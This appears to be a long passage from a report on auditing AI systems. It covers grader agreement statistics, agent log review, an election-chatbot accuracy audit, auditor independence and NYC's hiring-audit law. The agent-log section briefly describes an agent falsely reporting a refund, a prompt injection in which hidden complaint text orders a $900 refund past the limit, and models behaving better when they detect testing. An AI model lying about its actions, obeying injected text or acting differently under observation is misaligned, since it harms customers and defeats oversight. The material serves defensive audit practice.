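Agents' results also vary more on single tests than on average. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a benchmark in which only 79 per cent of single tests had the same verdict in all three repeats, yet the models' overall scores barely changed between repeats. An auditor can therefore have a dependable average and still not know whether the agent will complete a given task the next time it tries. One alarming transcript proves that a failure can happen, but is little evidence of how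 often it does.

### Grading by people

To decide whether an answer is a failure, testers usually check it against a rubric, a written list of what an acceptable answer must and must not contain. Specific questions, such as "Does it state the 30-day limit, and does it avoid promising free collection?", leave less room for disagreement than "Is this answer helpful?"

People can disagree widely even when they grade with the same rubric. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), which proposes using AI to examine students, reviews the evidence from education. In a study by Messer and colleagues, 28 people graded computing work with a shared rubric, and their agreement was close to zero. They were also inconsistent when they regraded work they had already marked. In a British examination for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. Checking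 a returns deadline is easier than marking a student's program, so an auditor's graders may agree more closely, but the auditor has to measure how closely they do.

The simplest measure is the share of answers on which two graders agree. It can be very flattering when failures are rare. Suppose a person and a model both grade 200 of the assistant's answers:

| | Model passes the answer | Model fails the answer |
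|---|---|---|
| Person passes the answer | 170 | 8 |
| Person fails the answer | 12 | 10 |

They agree on 180 of 200 answers, or 90 per cent. But a grader that passed everything without reading it would have agreed with the person on 178. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

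The person passes 89 per cent of answers and the model 91 per cent. Two graders who passed answers at random at these rates would agree 0.89 × 0.91 + 0.11 × 0.09 ≈ 0.82 of the time. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The grader that passes everything would score 0.

The table also shows that the model caught only 10 of the 22 failures the person found, which is probably the first result to look at for an audit.

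### Grading by another model

Few auditors can pay people to read 10,000 transcripts, so most large tests use a language model as the grader. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave it the question, the final answer and a reference answer or rubric, and asked only for a yes or no. This design is fairly safe because the grader compares two texts and doesn't need to know the answer. A grader that isn't given the retailer's policy may pass a reply that is fluent and polite but wrong.

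Model graders also have biases. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues described several in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. A model that compares two answers may rate the first one higher, or the longer one, even if the extra length adds nothing. The researchers also suspected that models rate their own writing higher, but had too little data to be sure. Models have changed a great deal since then, so an auditor should measure the errors of the grader in use. Two easy precautions are to swap the order of the answers and grade them again, and to use a grader from a different developer than the system under test.

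Kelly and colleagues took a version of that last precaution. They had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers that Gemini had marked wrong, and it flagged only 3 per cent of them as possibly correct, which suggests that few of these fails were unfair. Passing a wrong answer is the worse mistake in a safety audit, but the check did not cover answers that Gemini had marked right, so it cannot be used to estimate how often that happened.

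If people have graded a random sample of the same answers, the auditor can correct the model's figure:

true failure rate = (rate flagged by the model − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, the detection rate is 10 ÷ 22, or 45 per cent, and the false alarm rate is 8 ÷ 178, or 4.5 per cent. If the model then grades 2,000 more answers and flags 12 per cent, the corrected failure rate is about 18 per cent. With only 22 known failures, however, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 65 per cent, and the corrected rate anywhere from about 12 to 34 per cent. Having people grade more answers would narrow these ranges.

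### Reading an agent's log

The retailer's assistant can also move money. It may tell a customer that it has made a refund when it hasn't, so the auditor should not rely on its messages or its summary of what it did. The payment system's records are better evidence. To test the assistant without harming anyone, the auditor needs a copy of the order system with invented customers. The auditor also needs a log of every action that shows which tool the assistant used, the details it entered, and the result.

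Each test then gets two grades, for the result and for how the agent reached it. Suppose the agent handles 200 refund requests:

| | Followed the rules | Broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refund decision | 181 | 9 |
| Wrong refund decision | 6 | 4 |

Judged by results alone, the agent succeeded 190 times, or 95 per cent. In nine of those successes it broke a rule, which can be seen only in the log. It may, for example, have skipped the identity check for a customer who happened to be genuine, in which case an impostor would also have got the money.

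Because logs are long, a mixture of methods works best for reviewing them. A simple program can find every refund above $200 or every look-up of a customer who was not part of the conversation. An AI model can search for less predictable problems. People should read whatever the program and the model flag, plus a random sample of the rest to learn what the searches miss.

Auditors should also look at actions that were blocked. An attacker might send a complaint containing hidden text that tells the agent to ignore its limit and refund $900. If the agent tries to do so and the payment system refuses, no refund is made, but the agent has shown that it will follow a stranger's orders. The refund would have gone through if someone had raised the limit. An agent may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested, and language models in the résumé experiments often could tell. Test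 customers should therefore have realistic names, not names like "Test User 1".

### Seven chatbots and the US midterms

Before the November 2026 US elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test that involved most of these problems. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), by the nonprofit's founder, reported the interim results. The firm Dewey Digital questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search, and had analysed 151,872 answers by late October. The audit was uninvited and did not require any company to hand over data.

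The questions covered every candidate in 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governorships. Dewey Digital took the questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and kept the exact wording. This is a sensible substitute for chatbot logs, though people may type differently into a search box than into a chatbot. Some questions repeated attacks on Democratic candidates in ten key races. From September the firm also asked four questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas.

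In an October sample of chatbot answers about how to vote, 13.9 per cent were outdated or wrong on some stated fact, and 5.9 per cent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Gardner put the share of faulty voting answers at about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of the clear errors across all questions.

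Voting questions asked in Spanish led to a refusal, an error message or no answer 32 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English. An auditor who compares error rates should report these failures to answer alongside them, because a chatbot that refuses every question will never state a wrong deadline.

Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Software companies use this interface to send requests to the model from their own products, while ordinary users go through Anthropic's website or app. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers.

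Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since the test is supposed to measure what voters see. Anthropic says its election safeguards include directing people to accurate voting information, and a test that bypassed this safeguard would make Claude look worse than it is for those users. The nonprofit's reply is the right kind of answer, but it should support "comparable" with numbers. If 100 different questions had been sent through each route, error rates of 33 and 25 per cent would not differ significantly (z ≈ 1.25), even though a gap of eight percentage points would matter. To settle the argument, someone could send identical questions through both routes on the same day, have graders mark the answers without knowing which route was used, and apply McNemar's test to the pairs.

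The disputed figure may be the more relevant one for a company that builds on Claude. Such a company cannot assume that the developer interface includes the consumer app's safeguards, so it has to test its own product.

Gardner's figures are interim, and the full methodology will come with the final report. The figures are strong evidence that voters should check deadlines somewhere other than a chatbot, but weaker evidence for an exact ranking of chatbots, particularly because those products change from week to week.

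Other tests of election answers show how much the result depends on the grading criteria. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics, including elections. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36 per cent of the election answers contained a factual error, but 90 per cent failed once the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources. Factual accuracy is also hard to grade because, as ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out, voting rules differ between states, often between counties, and may change from one election to the next. The auditor's reference answers can therefore go out of date, just as the chatbot's do.

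### How often does anyone test the whole system?

In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and IMDA, the government agency for media and digital technology, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot to get companies to do this kind of testing. It paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 outside testing firms. The participants found that each use had its own risks and that nobody had suitable test data ready, so people and models had to create it. Checking only final outputs was sometimes not enough, and testers learned more by checking the steps in between. Testing at scale required AI models to grade outputs, but these graders needed careful design and comparison with human judgement.

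These lessons fit the procedure above and, unlike most research, they come from products in real businesses. But the organisers wanted to help a market for testing services grow, and the participants were describing their own work. The pilot shows that outside firms can test such systems, though it did not follow the products long enough to show whether the tests caught the failures that mattered later.

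Published research has concentrated on models. Davis and colleagues cite a finding by Rismani and colleagues that 57.3 per cent of measures for responsible AI apply to the model and only 3 per cent to the full system. For their own review, Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 search results, many of them duplicates, for audits that examined how an AI system's parts work with each other, with their surroundings or with other systems. They kept 58, of which about a third concerned healthcare and 12 per cent hiring.

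Nearly two thirds of the 58 documents proposed a new way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. Only 29 per cent dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. The searches date from November 2024, before companies used agents as widely as they do now, so these proportions have probably changed. Auditors still have too few worked examples and little evidence about which of the many frameworks find faults.

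The review also describes a failure that no set of test questions would catch. Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Claude without warning, which disrupted the service for more than 60 accounts. Its only recourse was an online form. An auditor of the furniture retailer could easily reproduce this failure by disconnecting the model and watching what happens to a customer halfway through a refund.

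Because so much depends on the set-up, readers need to know what the auditor tested. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard summary. It would include whether the test covered the model alone or the surrounding software too, what access the auditor had, and whether the safeguards were on. They scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models and found that 13 contained nothing about the auditor's access. The companies that make those models have far more staff for such work than a furniture retailer does, so reports on ordinary business systems may well be no better.

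Staufer and colleagues also recommend that auditors state what would make a result obsolete, such as further training of the model or a change to the software around it. For the retailer, that list should include a new returns policy, which would immediately make some previously correct answers wrong. A fixed timetable, like the quarterly retests in the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, is simpler to enforce but could leave such an error in place for weeks.

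## What makes an auditor independent?

Even if the furniture retailer had its assistant tested well, few people might believe the published result, because the retailer chose the testers, paid them and decided what they would examine. A commissioned auditor nearly always has at least a small stake in the result, since a client who dislikes the findings may not hire the auditor again.

Independence is a matter of degree. Bogen (2025), in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, places audits on a scale from internal reviews to adversarial audits by outsiders, and argues that each approach involves a tradeoff between access and credibility. A vendor's staff can see everything about a hiring tool but have the most reason to judge it favorably, while a journalist with an ordinary account has no such reason but can see very little. Most commercial audits fall between these two, and the contract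 largely determines where.

### How auditors lose their independence

Money is the most obvious pressure on an auditor's independence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many organisations that assess AI are small and so at risk of depending financially on the companies whose products they assess. Auditors can also depend on a company's goodwill. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the research group Redwood wrote that being blackballed by AI developers would be a setback but would not threaten the group's existence. It would threaten the existence of a firm that only does commissioned audits.

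A client can also influence an honest auditor's findings by choosing what the audit covers. If a vendor sells three hiring tools and has doubts about one, it can commission an audit of the other two. The auditor's report may be entirely true and still give employers the wrong impression. For this reason, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) calls for outside scrutiny with no constraint on its scope or on how the auditors describe their findings.

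Auditors are also less independent when the company they are auditing controls their access. Some testers of leading AI models told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test models before a release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Researchers also often have to share one connection with a cap on queries, which limits how many trials they can run. With fewer trials, finding no problems is weaker evidence that there are none.

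If the audited company can veto publication, the public may see only the audits that went well. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers who share non-public information can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication, usually under contracts that outsiders never see.

A company can also shop for a friendlier auditor. Suppose a tool is so close to the line that any honest auditor has an even chance of passing it. If the company quietly commissions three audits, and the auditors reach their judgements independently, the chance that at least one passes the tool is:

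1 − 0.5³ = 0.875

The company can publish that one and drop the others. None of the auditors has done anything wrong.

The last problem is self-review. A consultancy that designed an employer's safeguards would have to criticise its own work to report that they were inadequate. New York City's hiring law rules out auditors who helped develop the tool being audited, but a firm can have other ties to a client that are harder to spot.

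### The HireVue audit

In January 2021 HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments to employers, publicised an audit by ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue's announcement quoted the conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and argued in Fast Company that it did not support such a broad claim. The auditors had examined one particular use of the product. They had not examined the analysis of applicants' faces or the predictions of employees' performance, which had drawn much of the criticism of HireVue. (HireVue said at the same time that it had stopped analysing faces.)

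Engler's objection holds even if ORCAA acted honestly, because the client's advertising went beyond what ORCAA had examined. The pymetrics leaflet also claimed more than its auditor did. A contract could help by giving the auditor the right to approve, or publicly correct, any advertising that mentions the audit.

### What happened in financial auditing

Companies usually pay their financial auditors too, and the arrangement has failed badly. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, after its accounts turned out to have hidden large debts.

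Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave the job of hiring auditors to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers. The partner in charge of an audit has to hand over to someone else after five years. Members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top finance job with the client. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can fine them or ban them. Levies on listed companies and brokers pay for the board, so the audit firms do not choose or fund their own inspector.

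The client still pays for the audit under this system, but many other people can now check or punish the auditor. Even so, PCAOB inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39 per cent in 2024, the auditor had too little evidence for some part of its opinion. The inspectors choose many audits because they are riskier, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and weak evidence does not mean the accounts were wrong.

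Independence rules are not enough by themselves, as the case of the German payments company Wirecard shows. Wirecard collapsed in 2020 when it admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for years, and the Financial Times reported that for more than three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about the large sums Wirecard claimed to hold there. An auditor who accepts a hiring-software vendor's spreadsheet of selection rates without seeing the original logs takes the same kind of risk.

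AI auditors have few of these supports. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that other assurance professions took decades to build theirs. Financial auditors also start with agreed rules on how to measure profit, while an AI auditor may have to choose among fairness measures that conflict. That leaves more room for a client's wishes to influence the result.

### Remedies and what they cost

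Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for auditing the companies that build the most advanced models. Most of these safeguards have a counterpart in finance. Many of the researchers work for organisations that assess such models, so they have an interest in more auditing. But most of the safeguards would also restrict auditors, so self-interest is a less convincing explanation for the proposals. An employer or a regulator could adapt the safeguards to ordinary business systems.

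**Disclosure of financial ties** is the cheapest safeguard of an auditor's independence. The auditor publishes its fee, any other work it does for the client and any shares it holds in the client. The fee means little without the auditor's total revenue, because a $50,000 audit is 1 per cent of the income of a firm that earns $5 million but half the income of one that earns $100,000. Disclosure doesn't remove any conflict of interest, and an applicant rejected by the audited system has no good way to judge how far the conflict affected the findings.

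**Cooling-off periods** keep people from moving straight between a company and its auditor. Someone who hopes to work for a vendor next year has a reason to please it now, and someone who worked there last year may be judging friends or their own code. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period in both directions. This could make auditors hard to find in a field with few experts. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that an audit team needs expertise matching the development team's, role for role. Many people with that expertise have worked for developers. Barring them only from auditing their former employer would exclude fewer of them than barring them from auditing anyone in the industry.

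**Standard terms** would give every auditor the same minimum rights to set the scope, see the evidence and publish, so a company would gain nothing by looking for a firm willing to accept less. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. They also want auditors to be free to choose their methods and change the scope if they find something unexpected, which a rigid template could prevent. Standard terms would not stop a company from preferring lenient auditors or abandoning an audit that was going badly. To prevent that, companies would also have to disclose every audit they commission, including those they cancel.

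**Payment that the audited company does not control** would deal with the conflict more directly. Good evidence for this comes from outside AI, in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories instead got auditors who were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other teams repeated a sample of the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

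The researchers changed several things at once and later added bonuses for accuracy, so the result does not show how much the source of payment mattered on its own. The result should apply best to audits that another team can repeat, such as those that calculate selection rates from a hiring tool's logs. Judgements about whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable would be harder to recheck. A pool also needs someone to run it and a levy to fund it, and random assignment could send a specialist in résumé screening to audit an AI agent that handles refunds.

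**An oversight board** would audit the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006, a narrower safeguard, already sets impartiality requirements for bodies that certify companies' management of AI. A board would cost money, and large audit firms might dominate it or write standards that small competitors can't afford to meet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly constructed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

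### Protecting uninvited auditors

An uninvited auditor avoids most of these conflicts but may end up in court. Deborah Raji, who studies the accountability of algorithms, described the problem in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). Some companies had used anti-hacking laws or civil suits to stop outsiders from gathering data about their systems. Raji proposed three changes in the United States:

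- A national system for reporting incidents would help auditors decide which systems to examine first.
- An oversight board would certify auditors, set standards and supervise audits.
- A regulator would require companies to give certified auditors data. Raji suggested the Federal Trade Commission, which already has legal powers to obtain information from companies.

Under this plan, an auditor investigating a hiring tool could see its real decisions without the vendor's permission or money. But a board would have to decide which auditors to certify. Strict criteria might exclude the journalists and community groups who often discover problems, while lax criteria might let applicants' personal data reach people who could not keep it safe. Raji conceded in 2021 that the field had no professional code of conduct and no standard for a thorough audit, so the board would have had to write both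 first.

A legal safe harbour requires less of the company, because it protects people who test a system in good faith but does not oblige anyone to give them data. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and would keep them liable for real harm. Part of the legal risk in the United States has already shrunk. Christian Sandvig and other researchers wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating false profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. In 2020 a federal judge held that breaking such terms alone would not be a crime under the main anti-hacking law. A site can still close the researchers' accounts or try to sue them for breach of contract.

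Researchers who find a fault also need somewhere to report it. A speaker in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* said that a flaw in a model may affect every company that builds on it and that it is unclear whom to tell. If a researcher found that a résumé screener built on an OpenAI model misread foreign degrees, telling the screener's vendor would not help employers who used another product with the same flaw.

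### Grading independence

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that this is too crude for AI agents, partly because other agents increasingly do the auditing. They grade three things from 0 to 3. Two of the scales run roughly as follows:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | How hard is the evidence to fake? |
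|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company reviews itself | The agent's own account of what it did |
| 1 | A second team with the same bosses | Logs that the agent cannot alter but its provider can |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | Logs that nobody can alter unnoticed once they are recorded |
| 3 | An organisation that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Records that are also protected against fabrication before they are recorded |

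The remaining scale measures whether the auditor's tools share components, such as the underlying model, with the system under audit. A check that uses the same model scores 0, and one that relies on no AI model, such as a person repeating the work, scores 3.

Sharing a model matters because two copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a refund agent and an AI auditor each miss a proportion *p* of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a fault is:

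*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If each misses 20 per cent, the chance is 4 per cent when their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), 12 per cent when ρ is 0.5, and 20 per cent when they always miss the same faults (ρ = 1). In that last case the auditor adds nothing. Hiring more auditors of the same kind does not help much either, because *n* of them are worth only this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

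At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that above 2. Using a model from another developer may help less than hoped. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI graders from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 by the same formula. Even people or programs that share no components can fail on the same hard cases.

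The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose the furniture retailer hires an outside firm (2), which grades transcripts with the same model that runs the assistant (0) and relies on the vendor's ordinary logs (1). The audit gets a 0. If people check the transcripts instead, the grade rises to 1, limited by the logs. The vendor could improve the logs by computing a short code from each new batch of entries and sending it to an outside body at once. If someone later changed an entry, the batch's code would no longer match the one the outside body holds.

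Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate that a conventional internal audit of an agent, using a second agent and the provider's logs, would find 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. This estimate comes from a model with assumed values, not from real audits. For example, they assume that when an auditor comes from the same model family as the agent, 90 per cent of its misses have a cause the two share. The formulas are more useful than the estimate, because an auditor can replace the assumed values with measured ones.

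A single grade hides a lot, so a reader should ask for all three. The grade also doesn't measure the audit's quality. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a highly independent audit can address the wrong question, and that a genuine record can be incomplete. They therefore want auditors to declare what each important record covers and leaves out. They think a conventional audit is enough for simple systems that score applications and leave the decision to a human.

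### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control for the most advanced models. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" checks it again, and independent directors oversee all three layers. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding.

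On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, so the auditors may start before they have many standards to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

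Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules. Both firms sell audits and would gain from rules that kept out cheaper competitors. A-LIGN acknowledges this, arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. Still, the gap they describe is real, because a company could satisfy the accord's wording by using a firm that had designed the company's controls, as long as it called that firm independent.

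A bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) in July would define a large developer's "third party verifier" to exclude the developer's affiliates. That would stop a company from using its own subsidiary, but not necessarily from using an outside firm that depends on its fees.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow evaluators to publish

Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun giving outside evaluators access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI, would get access like that of employees. It added that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR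 and three other organisations, each working within an agreed scope. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic can redact too, and has done so heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

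Anthropic's chief executive had promised that the company would not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Edwards and Chiodo also worry that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff will become reluctant to criticise them.

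METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. That is how the public knows about the problem. A vendor of hiring software could give its auditor the same right, which would cost almost nothing and reveal no trade secrets. An employer reading the audit would then at least know how much evidence was missing.

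## What happened when New York City required audits of hiring tools?

The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI work under voluntary agreements with the companies, but the New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) made audits of hiring tools compulsory. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. The law is also a practical trial of output testing, because auditors have to report how a tool's results differ between groups but don't have to inspect its training data.

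The council passed the law in November 2021, to take effect in January 2023. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection put two drafts of its rules out for public comment and did not start enforcing the law until 5 July 2023.

### What the law requires

The law applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and which employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening people for jobs or promotions. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase narrowly. Software meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

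An employer needs an audit if it gives a tool's score 40 per cent of the weight and gives experience and a writing test 30 per cent each. If it changes the weights to 30, 35 and 35 per cent, it no longer needs one, although the same software still scores the same applicants. The law also covers only tools in which a computer at least partly determines which information matters and how much. A filter whose rules a recruiter wrote by hand is therefore outside the law, however many people it rejects.

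An employer that uses a covered tool has three main duties:

- It must have an independent auditor test the tool no more than a year before using it.
- It must post a summary on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants, the selection rate and impact ratio for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.
- It must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess. They can ask for a different selection process, but the rule does not oblige the employer to offer one.

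The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also can't work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, and the rule doesn't require the auditor to have a licence or particular training.

The required ratios cover two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and the 14 combinations of the two, or 23 in all. Auditors may do more. Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave much to the auditor, including what access to seek and whether to examine only the tool or the whole hiring process around it.

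An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for the first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although failures to notify applicants count separately and could raise the total.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The rule's example is an invented employer that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of the 16 Hispanic men score above the median, but only 3 of the 12 Asian women do, so the Asian women's impact ratio is 0.33. The ratio for white applicants is 0.58. This employer has met the audit requirement, and the law lets it keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, and a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the local ones.

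### Few employers published an audit

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits on the websites of 391 employers. The students searched as a determined job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the results and asked employers to correct any mistakes. They found 18 employers that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice about using a hiring tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

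Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. It may be waiting for an auditor, hiding a bad result, or posting its audit where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers don't know which employers the law covers, so they can count the ones that have complied but not the ones that have broken it.

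Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may well be right, but whether it applies depends on how much weight a hiring manager gives to the tool's score, and nobody outside the company can see that. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not the kind the law covers. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

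The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. But Gerchick and colleagues got a similar result from a longer search, finding audits for roughly 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies after hundreds of hours of work over about 18 months. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applications. That comparison is too harsh, since much of this software may not score applicants, or may not carry enough weight in decisions to fall under the law.

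Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad audit. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's penalties. In interviews for a companion study by Lara Groves and colleagues, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. People in the industry also said many tools on the market, if not most, violate the four-fifths rule.

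The published audits show much better results than that. Wright and colleagues found 13 different reports with 386 measurements, only nine of which were ratios below 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began, perhaps because it had stopped using the tool. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot prove that employers withhold bad results, but the interviews make it likely that some do. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

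### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Counting each tool and position separately, they found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations and carried out by 11 auditors. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had already criticised audits under the law as incomplete. The team published its data and code, so others can check the counts.

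At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This is compatible with the small number of low ratios in the Cornell study, because a full audit contains so many of them. Of the 23 ratios, three belong to the most-selected group in each comparison and are always 1.0. If each of the other 20 had a 3 per cent chance of being below 0.8, and they were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be:

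1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 0.46

So the 53 per cent figure does not mean that half the tools discriminate. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, where groups are smaller and chance has more effect. None came from comparing men with women overall. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest had no clear pattern.

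The audits also differed in how they calculated the ratios. The rule always compares groups with the most-selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits had at least one that did. Most of these were audits of HireVue tools by DCI Consulting Group, which had combined results in a way that sometimes made another group the basis for comparison.

Some auditors and vendors drew stronger conclusions than such data can support. BABL AI, which also audited the pymetrics games, gave passes to a matching tool from the company Eightfold in audits whose data lacked race or sex for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL audit that recorded a failure of any kind. Clients could have kept failed audits private, so this doesn't necessarily mean BABL is lenient, but it gives job seekers little reason to be reassured by a pass.

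### Other employers' applicants and invented ones

Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. An employer may rely on records pooled from many employers if it contributed some of its own, and the rule sets no minimum contribution. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other companies' records.

Pooling records from different employers can hide a large disparity at one of them. Suppose a vendor pools 100,000 records, half of them for women. Every employer's tool selects 50 per cent of men, and all but one select 50 per cent of women. The remaining employer supplied records for 250 men and 250 women, and its tool selects only 25 per cent of women. That employer's own impact ratio for women is 0.50, but the pooled ratio is 0.998, and the employer can post the pooled figure on its website.

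Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on HireVue tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses. The rule allows this, but a reader might mistake the four reports for four separate pieces of evidence.

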